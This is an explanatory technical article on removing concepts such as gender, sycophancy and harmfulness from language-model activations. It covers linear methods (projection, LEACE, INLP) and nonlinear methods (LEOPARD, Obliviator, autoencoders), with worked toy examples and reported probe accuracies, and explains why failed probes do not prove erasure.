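# Removing sycophancy, gender and safety-related directions from large language models by representation editing: what it can and cannot guarantee

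## What does it mean to remove a concept from a language model?

Representation editing techniques change a neural network's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally, without rewording its input. Concept erasure is the branch that tries to delete one piece of information from those numbers, such as the gender of the person a text describes, and leave the rest unchanged. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for doing this. The first is fairness, since a system that screens job applicants should not base its choice on gender or race. The second is scientific, since if removing a concept changes the outputs, researchers learn something about what the model relied on. The same tools apply to traits that developers would like to remove from a chatbot, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes.

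### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as having two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

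Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Every token therefore has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which, in the description in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), serves as a shared channel between the components of different layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum. After layer ℓ,

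h_ℓ = h_0 + (all attention updates up to layer ℓ) + (all feed-forward updates up to layer ℓ),

where h_0 is the vector from the initial lookup. An activation, in the sense used from here on, is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. It is long: 896 numbers in the smallest and 5,376 in the largest of the thirteen language models that Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, edited.

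A single number in that list seldom means anything by itself. The residual stream's arithmetic gives no special role to individual coordinates over mixtures of them, so a concept can lie along any direction in the space. Activations sit further along a concept's direction when the concept is present than when it is absent. If d is a vector of length 1 pointing that way, the dot product d·h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) measures how much of the concept the activation h contains. The idea that models represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. They also warn that finding one direction that works does not show that it is the model's only representation of the concept.

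### Finding a direction

A researcher starts with labeled texts, such as biographies of women and biographies of men. They run the texts through the model, store the activations at some layer, and look for how the activations differ between the two groups.

The simplest method, the difference of means, averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) calls this the standard method in current practice. Suppose the averages in a toy model whose activations have two numbers are (5, 5) and (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

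The alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation while the model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results. These weights form a vector, so the probe also gives a direction, which may differ from the difference of means. The difference of means depends only on the average of each group, while the probe's direction also depends on how much the activations vary within each group. The probe may therefore give a large weight to a coordinate where the groups differ slightly but consistently. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot, so it does not reduce to a single direction.

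Both recipes require choosing which tokens' activations to use, because each layer produces one activation per token. Zhang and colleagues describe the two usual options as taking the activation at a single position, often the last, or averaging over all positions.

### Two edits, worked by hand

For the same direction d = (0.6, 0.8), the activation h = (6, 3) has a component along d of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.

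The first edit subtracts a fixed amount of the direction:

h − c d

The researcher picks the number c. With c = 5, the activation becomes (6, 3) − (3, 4) = (3, −1), and its component along d falls from 6 to 1. Subtracting a vector like this while the model runs, to change what it writes, is called steering. Adding the vector instead increases the component along d.

Projection, also called directional ablation, measures the component first and then removes exactly that much:

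h − (d·h) d

Here d·h is 6, so the result is (6, 3) − (3.6, 4.8) = (2.4, −1.8). The component along d is now 0.6 × 2.4 − 0.8 × 1.8 = 0.

We need a second activation to see how the two edits differ, because on a single activation they seem to differ only in strength. We use (3, −1), which differs from the first activation only along d.

| Activation | Component along d | After subtracting 5d | After projection |
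|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 6 | (3, −1) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| (3, −1) | 1 | (0, −5) | (2.4, −1.8) |

Fixed subtraction moves both points by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same, while projection makes them identical. Projection also sends both group averages, (5, 5) and (2, 1), to (0.8, −0.6), while subtraction preserves the gap between them. So subtracting a fixed vector from every activation may well change a model's behaviour, but a newly trained probe can still detect the concept as well as before.

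Projection sets the component to zero, which may be an unnatural value. In the toy example, the groups have average components of 7 and 2, so a component of 0 lies outside the range between them. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a variant that sets the component to the midpoint between the two averages, here 4.5, which would turn (6, 3) into (5.1, 1.8). They had found that plain projection could leave Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers.

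### Where the edit happens

The least intrusive option is to edit stored vectors. Avitan and colleagues took 12,000 examples for each concept, saved one vector per example from the middle layer of each model, and edited the saved copies. They then tested what a probe could still find in those copies. They did not put the edited vectors back into the models, so their results don't show how the edits would affect the models' writing.

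To affect the output, the edit must run inside the model, as an extra step between layers, each time the model processes text. It can run at one layer or at all of them, but if it runs at only one, later layers can write along d again. Belrose and colleagues proposed concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn, and Karvonen and Marks likewise applied their edit at every layer and every token position.

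Projection can also go into the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. The reason lies in the sum that makes up the residual stream. Projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each term and then adding, so keeping d out of the stream only requires keeping it out of the initial lookup vectors and out of each update. A block produces its update by multiplying by an output matrix W. Replace W with

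W − d (dᵀW)

and the block can no longer write anything along d, whatever its input. The lookup table and any constant terms need the same treatment. (A model that rescales a block's output before adding it to the stream needs a further correction.) The result is a modified model that runs without any extra step and behaves as if someone were projecting out d after every block. Fixed subtraction is easier still to build in, since it amounts to changing a constant that a block adds.

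### Three concepts and their labels

An eraser removes whatever distinguishes the examples labelled one way from those labelled the other, so what it erases depends on the labels. Sycophancy, gender and safety have rather different kinds of labels.

For sycophancy, the label describes how an answer relates to the user. Avitan and colleagues use a question set from Ethan Perez and colleagues. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which follows the same design, the user states an opinion and asks the model to agree, for example with "Don't you agree?", and an automatic scorer gives 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement and 0.5 for something in between. The score does not depend on whether the opinion is correct. This is only one of several things researchers mean by sycophancy.

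The gender labels come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built from web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. Half of the biographies are 72 tokens or shorter. They took each person's occupation from the opening sentence, which they then removed. In their invented example, the classifier has to work out that Nancy Lee is a nurse from the rest of her biography, which says that she graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. They took gender from the pronouns, and acknowledge that a two-way gender label leaves out people who do not fit it.

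Gender and occupation are correlated in this dataset, which makes it a demanding test. Women account for 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A simple word-counting classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". On a sample balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, classifiers still recovered gender from the remaining text with 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy. Words such as "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and so many other words correlate with it that deleting them all was not feasible. This difficulty is a large part of the argument for editing activations instead of text.

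The safety labels come from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset assembled at Peking University. It contains 265,000 pairs of a question and a model-written answer. Human annotators working with an AI system judged whether each pair was harmful, under 19 categories from insults to cybercrime and human trafficking, and graded the harmful pairs by severity. They judged helpfulness separately. The safety label therefore describes the content of an exchange, not whether a model is about to refuse a request, which has a separate direction.

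### Two tests of success

The readability test measures whether a probe can still detect the concept after the edit. A researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations and compares its accuracy with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Leakage is the amount by which the probe exceeds that rate. In the gender data of Avitan and colleagues, the majority-class rate is 53.9%, so a new probe with 60% accuracy would mean a leakage of 6.1 percentage points. The probe must be new because an edit can hide the concept from the classifier that guided it while another classifier can still detect it. A second probe checks whether the edit preserved a control concept: profession for gender, helpfulness for safety, and what Avitan and colleagues call answer preference for sycophancy. Without this check, replacing every activation with zeros would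 count as perfect erasure. Avitan and colleagues describe their figures as measurements with one fixed kind of probe, not as a guarantee that the concept can't be recovered.

The behaviour test measures whether the model acts differently after the edit, and it doesn't use a probe. Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the candidate's name, and compared how often each version was selected for an interview, with and without the edit. They say they want to neutralise the influence of these attributes on decisions, without necessarily erasing the model's representation of them.

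Success on either test does not imply success on the other. Subtracting a fixed vector, for example, can change a model's answers while leaving the concept fully readable. Conversely, removing information that the model did not use will not change its output, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a probe's high accuracy does not mean the model uses the information the probe found.

Belrose and colleagues point out that a model's output can depend on a concept only if its internal states carry information about that concept. If no classifier of a certain kind can predict the concept better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided that kind of classifier is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear guardedness means only that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. The layers after an edit are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the concept.

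## What does linear erasure guarantee?

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues proved that activations are linearly guarded if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. They also derived the smallest edit that makes these averages equal, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

Activations linearly guard a concept if, under every convex loss function, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor, such as a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, given the correct label, and is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes.

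### Equal averages, zero covariance and useless predictors

Take a concept that is either present (z = 1) or absent (z = 0). Let p be the share of examples with the concept, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without it. Three conditions are equivalent:

- The averages are equal, μ₁ = μ₀.
- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label, so it doesn't tend to be higher or lower when the concept is present.
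- The activations linearly guard the concept.

Arithmetic connects the averages to the covariance. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which here gives

Cov(h, z) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

As long as both groups have members, p(1 − p) is not zero, so the covariance vanishes exactly when the averages agree.

Equal averages imply guardedness when the loss is convex. If we replace every activation with the average of its group, a linear predictor's output for each example becomes its average output over that group. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss. If both groups have the same average, every example now has the same activation and receives the same prediction. The predictor's original loss was therefore at least as high as that of some constant guess.

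Conversely, suppose the averages differ. The best constant guess under cross-entropy assigns the concept probability p for every example. At that guess, the predictor's weights are zero, and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), the negative of the covariance. Small weights along μ₁ − μ₀ therefore reduce the loss below that of the constant guess, so guardedness fails.

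Belrose and colleagues also show that every linear score computed from guarded activations has the same average in both groups. A linear hiring score would therefore average the same for men and women, though one group could still get more high scores.

### The smallest sufficient edit

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. It makes the averages equal exactly when its matrix maps their difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to zero. Many matrices do this, including the one that maps every activation to zero. Of the affine edits that make the averages equal, LEACE has the lowest mean squared distance between the original and edited activations.

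Finding it takes some care because the numbers in an activation are correlated with one another and vary by different amounts. LEACE deals with both complications by whitening, a change of coordinates after which the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. In whitened coordinates, nothing along the concept's direction can be linearly reconstructed from the other directions, so projecting out that one direction loses only what has to go. LEACE then reverses the whitening. The whole edit is

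LEACE(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the overall average activation, W is the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ), W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P keeps only the part along the whitened difference Wδ.

For a binary concept, and if Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

LEACE(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

LEACE combines the two methods for finding a direction. It moves each activation along the difference of means, δ, and the direction of the weights that a least-squares probe would learn, Σ⁻¹δ, determines how far. An activation at the overall average stays where it is, so LEACE avoids the unnatural zero component that plain projection can produce. Karvonen and Marks handled the same problem with a midpoint.

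Plain projection along the difference of means uses δ both to measure how much to remove and as the direction of removal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this edit and called it mean projection. It also makes the averages equal, so it provides the same guarantee as LEACE, but it generally changes the activations more than necessary. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two edits are identical if the activations have an average of zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Model activations don't usually meet these conditions.

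Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four equally likely activations, each a pair of numbers. The first number is 1 or −1 and is unrelated to the concept. The second is 1 more than the first if the concept is present and 1 less if it is absent.

| Activation | Concept | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
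| (−1, 0) | present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The averages of the two groups are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ points along the second number, and mean projection sets that number to zero. LEACE instead replaces the second number with the best linear guess from the first number, which is unrelated to the concept. After either edit, activations with and without the concept are identical. The mean squared distance from the original activations is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

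LEACE makes the smallest edit in the sense that it changes activations by the least mean squared distance of any affine edit that guards the concept. This holds for every measure of squared length that comes from an inner product, including those that weight some directions more than others. It doesn't guarantee the smallest change in what the model writes. LEACE can also lengthen individual activations, as it does with (1, 0) in the table, which an orthogonal projection such as mean projection never does. Still, smaller edits do seem to damage the model less in practice. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a multi-class counterpart of mean projection.

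### Removing one classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the standard approach before these one-step methods. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction of its weights, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing the majority class.

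A single round of INLP is rarely enough, because projecting out a direction makes the group averages equal only if that direction is parallel to δ, and a classifier's weights usually are not. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute this to the classifier that INLP commonly uses, a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two groups. That gap depends only on the points at the edges of the groups and not on the many points in the interior, so the groups may remain quite distinguishable after the projection.

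The four activations in the table show how much information the extra rounds can destroy. The gap between activations with and without the concept is widest along (−1, 1), since the second number minus the first is always 1 with the concept and −1 without it. Projecting out that direction gives (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), in the order of the table. The concept is present in the first and third of these, so the averages still differ and a threshold at 1 classifies three of the four correctly. A second round removes the only remaining direction, so INLP reduces all four activations to zero and loses even the first number, which LEACE preserved exactly.

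Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. Before erasure, a linear classifier could separate the 7,500 most male-associated words from the 7,500 most female-associated ones without error. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, though a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiments and found that a single mean projection achieved the same result as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

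They also checked whether INLP's additional rounds had any benefit of their own. Vectors edited with INLP agreed better with human judgements of word similarity than those edited with mean projection, with a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373. But mean projection followed by projections along random directions produced the same improvement, so the improvement had little to do with gender. This matters if researchers use erasure to find out what a model relies on, because random damage can look like an effect of the concept. In an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP to erase 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and after INLP a classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

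### Shrinking a direction does not erase it

All of these edits set some component of the activation to a fixed value. A weaker edit would only shrink it. Suppose a filter reduces a component of +2 or −2 to +0.2 or −0.2. A probe trained before the edit may fail, but a new probe with ten times the weight on that component will give the same answers as the old probe did before the edit.

A linear probe can still read a concept after any invertible affine edit, such as subtracting a fixed vector. If the edited activation is h′ = m + A(h − m), where A is an invertible matrix and m is a fixed vector, then a probe with weights w on the original activations has an exact equivalent on the edited ones, with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and an adjusted constant. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) proves that its measure of how well a least-squares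 probe can recover concepts, and of how concepts overlap, does not change under any invertible affine edit.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this on a soft filter called a conceptor complement, which shrinks activations most along the directions in which examples of the target trait vary most, but never to zero. They applied it to three language models and seven traits, including sycophancy, then trained new linear probes and tested them on questions that were not used to fit the edits or the probes. They report balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes and is 50% at chance.

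| Edit | Balanced accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3% |
| Soft filter | 89.3% |
| Projection along one random direction | 89.3% |
| LEACE | 66.3% |
| INLP, 20 directions | 66.9% |

In practice, a limit on the size of a probe's weights, which is common in training, can make a severely shrunken concept look erased. A soft filter may still affect the model's behaviour, because the later layers have fixed weights and can't adjust to compensate as a new probe would.

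### A concept that survives equal averages

A concept can be easy to recover from activations even if their average is the same whether the concept is present or absent. Suppose each activation has two numbers, m and s, and the concept is present half of the time. The number m is +2 if the concept is present and −2 if it is absent. The number s is +3 or −3 if the concept is present and +1 or −1 if it is absent, with both signs equally likely.

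The average activation (m, s) is (2, 0) with the concept and (−2, 0) without it. Because m and s are uncorrelated, s does not help reconstruct m, so LEACE sets m to zero, as mean projection would. Both groups then have an average of (0, 0), so the theorem applies.

The concept can still be detected from the size of s, because the rule "present if |s| is greater than 2" is right every time. The rule isn't linear, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but a neural network can easily compute it. If one unit outputs the positive part of s and another outputs the positive part of −s, their sum is |s|. The feed-forward block after an edit could compute |s| this way and make the concept linearly readable again.

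More surprisingly, a linear rule also works. "Present if s is greater than 2" is right 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is compatible with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. Every error counts the same, however far the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, whereas convex losses are higher for larger errors. For example, the hinge loss used in support vector machines is zero when the score in the correct direction is at least 1, and 1 minus that score otherwise.

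| Concept | s | Score (s − 2) | Correct? | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 3 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| present | −3 | −5 | no | 6 |
| absent | 1 | −1 | yes | 0 |
| absent | −1 | −3 | yes | 0 |

The single error has such a large loss that the average loss is 1.5, while a constant score of 0 has a loss of 1. Dividing all scores by ten lowers the average to exactly 1, and no linear score can go below that. A linear probe trained in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy, will therefore learn to ignore s and have an accuracy of 50% on these data, even though a rule with 75% accuracy exists.

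Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out a similar weakness of mean projection. A few extreme examples can pull a group's average far from most of the group, so a linear classifier can still separate most examples after the edit makes the averages coincide. They devised an alternative that replaces the average with a kind of multidimensional median and guarantees a minimum number of classification errors. For groups of 6,000 activations with 896 numbers each, that minimum is only seven errors. They also proved that for some datasets no projection along a single direction can do much better.

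A small remaining advantage in loss also doesn't guarantee low accuracy. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. If that probability is 51%, the classifier is right every time, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 it would get by giving each label 50%.

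### Which data, which place, which labels

The theorem guarantees equal averages only on the data used to compute the averages and covariances. On new data, the averages will differ slightly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this gap for vectors that represent images. If the concept was clearly present before erasure, the squared gap, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples used for fitting.

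Razdan and Balamurugan fitted each eraser on 120 examples, with activations of 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. This low ratio of examples to dimensions probably explains much of the 66.3% that remained after LEACE in their test. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens for their experiments on LLaMA.

He and colleagues conclude that only a test on fresh examples is informative. If a researcher fits LEACE and then trains a probe on the same data, the probe is mathematically certain to fail, so its failure provides no evidence about new text.

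Even on the fitting data, the guarantee covers only each group's overall average. Gender can be linearly unreadable across all biographies and still readable among nurses alone. The paper that introduced INLP acknowledged this, and trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession to address it. Where the concept is correlated with a useful property, as gender is with profession, equalising the overall averages also removes some information about that property.

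The guarantee also applies only to the layer and token positions that were edited. The concept may remain at other positions or reappear in later layers, and applying LEACE at every layer only partly addresses this.

Finally, the theorem's guarantee applies only to the concept as labeled. If the sycophancy labels record only agreement with the user's opinion, LEACE may leave excessive praise of the user's poetry unchanged, unless the model represents that praise along the same direction.

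### How a classifier with several classes can re-expose the concept

Erasure is commonly used to remove gender from activations before training a second classifier on them, for example to predict a person's profession. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell examined whether this guarantees that the second classifier's predictions are free of gender when the classifier is log-linear, meaning that it computes a linear score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities.

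Under certain assumptions, linear erasure guarantees that a linear profession classifier with two classes cannot leak gender through its predictions. The classifier chooses a profession by checking whether a linear score is above or below a threshold. Guessing gender from its prediction therefore amounts to predicting gender from a thresholded linear score, which is impossible if erasure has ruled out all such predictors.

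The condition is stricter than what LEACE provides, since LEACE rules out improvements in convex loss but not every useful threshold. The rule "s is greater than 2" is a two-class linear classifier, and the concept is always present when its output is yes. For data in which both groups are equally common, Ravfogel and colleagues also prove an accuracy-based bound. If no linear classifier can predict the concept with accuracy more than ε above chance, then for any linear classifier, the difference between the two groups' rates of yes plus the difference between their rates of no is at most 4ε. In the example, ε is 0.25, so the bound is 1. The rule reaches this bound because its output is yes for half of the examples with the concept and none of those without it, so the groups' rates of yes differ by 0.5, as do their rates of no.

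If the classifier has more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. Ravfogel and colleagues give a counterexample with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. The concept is present in the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent in those at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups have the average (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. Suppose a classifier has four classes with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). For the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it chooses the first class. It likewise assigns each of the other points to the class for its quadrant. The concept can then be read from the predicted class, since it is present in the first and third classes and absent in the other two.

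The average of any individual score does not reveal the concept, but which score is highest can, because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if a set of linear boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, some classifier with enough classes can reveal the concept almost perfectly.

They then looked for such classifiers in real data, using BERT's activations for the Bias in Bios biographies. They removed gender with RLACE, a method that finds a projection by training it against a linear classifier. Afterwards, linear probes predicted gender at most two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority class. The researchers then trained a classifier with several arbitrary classes so that its choice of class would reveal gender. With four to eight classes, its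 choice revealed gender perfectly. This shows that such classifiers exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Classifiers trained normally to tell two professions apart leaked much less about gender than ones built to leak it.

The result also means that a language model's choice of words may still depend on a linearly erased concept. Earlier work argued that the model's last step cannot recover such a concept because the output layer is linear. That layer's scores for the possible next tokens are linear in the activation, but the model then converts them into probabilities and selects one token out of many thousands, and these steps are not linear.

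## Can erasure also defeat nonlinear probes?

In tests, nonlinear methods have lowered a probe's accuracy at reading gender from 99% to within a few percentage points of guessing. No method has been proven to completely remove a concept from a real model's activations. A guarantee proved in an October 2026 paper assumes that training has already made the edited activations independent of the concept.

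Linear erasure alone barely affects a nonlinear probe. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) applied LEACE to BERT's activations for the Bias in Bios biographies, then trained a small neural network to predict gender from the edited activations. The network was 98.6% accurate, compared with 99.4% before the edit and 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

### From equal averages to equal distributions

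An edit defeats every possible probe only if the edited activations are statistically independent of the concept. This means their whole distribution, not only their average, is the same for every value of the concept. An edited activation then carries no information about the concept, so no probe, however complex, can beat a constant guess.

The earlier example of a concept that survives equal averages shows the difference. After LEACE, only the number s still varies. It is 3 or −3 with the concept and 1 or −1 without it. The average of s is zero in both groups, but the average of s² is 9 with the concept and 1 without it. Even if an edit also equalised the average of s², the groups might still differ in the average of s⁴ or another function. Independence requires every function of the activation to have the same average in both groups.

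Kernels make it possible to compare infinitely many such averages at once. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two activations are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the activations and σ is a width that the researcher picks. The score is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses these scores to compare two groups:

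MMD² = (average similarity within the first group) + (average similarity within the second group) − 2 × (average similarity across the groups).

If both groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example, with σ = 1, the three averages are 0.50, 0.57 and 0.07, so MMD² is 0.93 even though the two groups have the same mean.

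A related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), is large when examples with similar labels also tend to have similar activations. If label similarity is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC for a two-valued concept equals 2p²(1 − p)² times MMD², where p is the share of examples with the concept. For a two-valued gender label, HSIC and MMD² therefore differ only by a factor that depends on p.

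Older kernel methods applied a linear eraser to the features that one kernel implies. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only linear probes on those features, so a nonlinear probe on them can still recover the concept. *LEACE* also notes that erasers fitted with one kernel do not work well against others. The newer methods edit the activation first and then measure how strongly the result depends on the concept, which is a harder optimisation problem with no exact formula for the solution.

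### Why failed probes do not prove independence

A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, trained in one way, did not find the concept. Akbari and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to remove gender. Neural-network probes then did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel was still right about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the edited vectors into fewer dimensions, new neural-network probes did about as well as the support vector machine. Compression cannot add information, so the edited vectors still contained information about gender, and the first probes had failed because they were hard to train.

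*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a similar case with toxicity, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B. One edit matched the averages and covariances of activations from toxic and non-toxic prompts, which lowered a new probe's accuracy from 86.8% to 71.3%. But the edit was invertible, so it could not have removed any information. Reversing it and training another probe brought accuracy back up to 84.9%. If activations depend on a concept, only an irreversible edit can make them independent of it.

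A small kernel measure does not prove erasure either. In the example, dividing s by 100 while keeping σ at 1 lowers MMD² from 0.93 to less than a millionth, yet the rule "present if |s| is greater than 0.02" is still right every time. Obliviator and the 2026 method avoid this rescaling problem by normalising each vector before they measure dependence. The general problem remains, because a kernel barely detects differences on a scale much finer than its width.

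A finite sample can provide evidence that two variables are dependent, but it cannot rule out a dependence too weak or too complicated to show up in that sample.

### How three methods make the groups match

LEOPARD, the method of Saillenfest and Lemberger, is an orthogonal projection that removes many directions at once. The researcher chooses how many dimensions, r, to keep. Training then searches for an r-dimensional subspace in which the two groups have the same distribution, by minimising

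MMD²(projected activations with the concept, projected activations without it) + γ‖UᵀU − I‖².

The columns of the matrix U span the subspace, and the second term, weighted by γ, keeps them nearly perpendicular to each other and close to length 1. After training, the method replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. The method works much better if a version of LEACE removes the linear signal first. When it kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a probe predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy with this step and 82.1% without it.

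Projections remove more information than necessary when a concept is stored nonlinearly. In the example, a projection can erase the concept only by deleting s, including its sign, which is unrelated to the concept. A nonlinear edit could discard only the size of s and keep the sign.

Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, uses a sequence of small neural networks. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a network whose output has a low HSIC with the concept and a high HSIC with both the original activation and the input to this round. If labels for a useful property such as profession are available, the output should have a high HSIC with those too.
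2. Among functions of the network's output that have zero covariance with the concept, find the ones most strongly related to the information worth keeping. Their values become the input to the next round.

The rounds continue until probes do about as well as guessing. Akbari and colleagues also tried using a single network for the whole erasure. Accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete.

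The 2026 method of Simai and colleagues is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns an activation h into a code v of 512 numbers. The decoder, D, receives the code together with the concept label z and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − D(v, z)‖²

plus λ times the HSIC between v and z, where λ sets the strength of erasure. Because the decoder gets the label separately, the code does not need to contain the concept. The HSIC term penalises any trace of it, while the reconstruction term penalises the loss of anything else. The code then serves as the erased activation. In the example, the ideal code is the sign of s, since the decoder can work out the whole original activation from that sign and the label.

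### Results on gender

All three methods have results for BERT's activations on Bias in Bios, with profession as the control concept.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
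| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The first four rows are from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last three from Simai and colleagues, who used a larger probe with five hidden layers, so small differences between the two sets mean little. The 18-point gap in profession accuracy between the autoencoder and Obliviator without profession labels is more informative because the same researchers tested both with the same probes, though they had a stake in the outcome. They trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a typical run may do worse.

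Other kinds of probe recovered little more gender information from the autoencoder's codes. A support vector machine predicted gender with 54.3% accuracy, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 56.8%, compared with a majority-class rate of 53.7%. Results on other models were mixed. With activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, gender accuracy was about 57% and profession accuracy 76%. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was about 63%, a leakage of roughly nine percentage points, and profession accuracy was about 81%.

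Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the same four models, including GPT-2, and report the highest accuracy among ten probes at each stage. Erasure brought accuracy on gender close to the majority-class rate for all four, but the loss in profession accuracy depended heavily on the model. When the team used profession labels during erasure, DeepSeek's activations lost only a little profession accuracy, which suggests that much of the loss on BERT comes from how BERT stores gender and profession.

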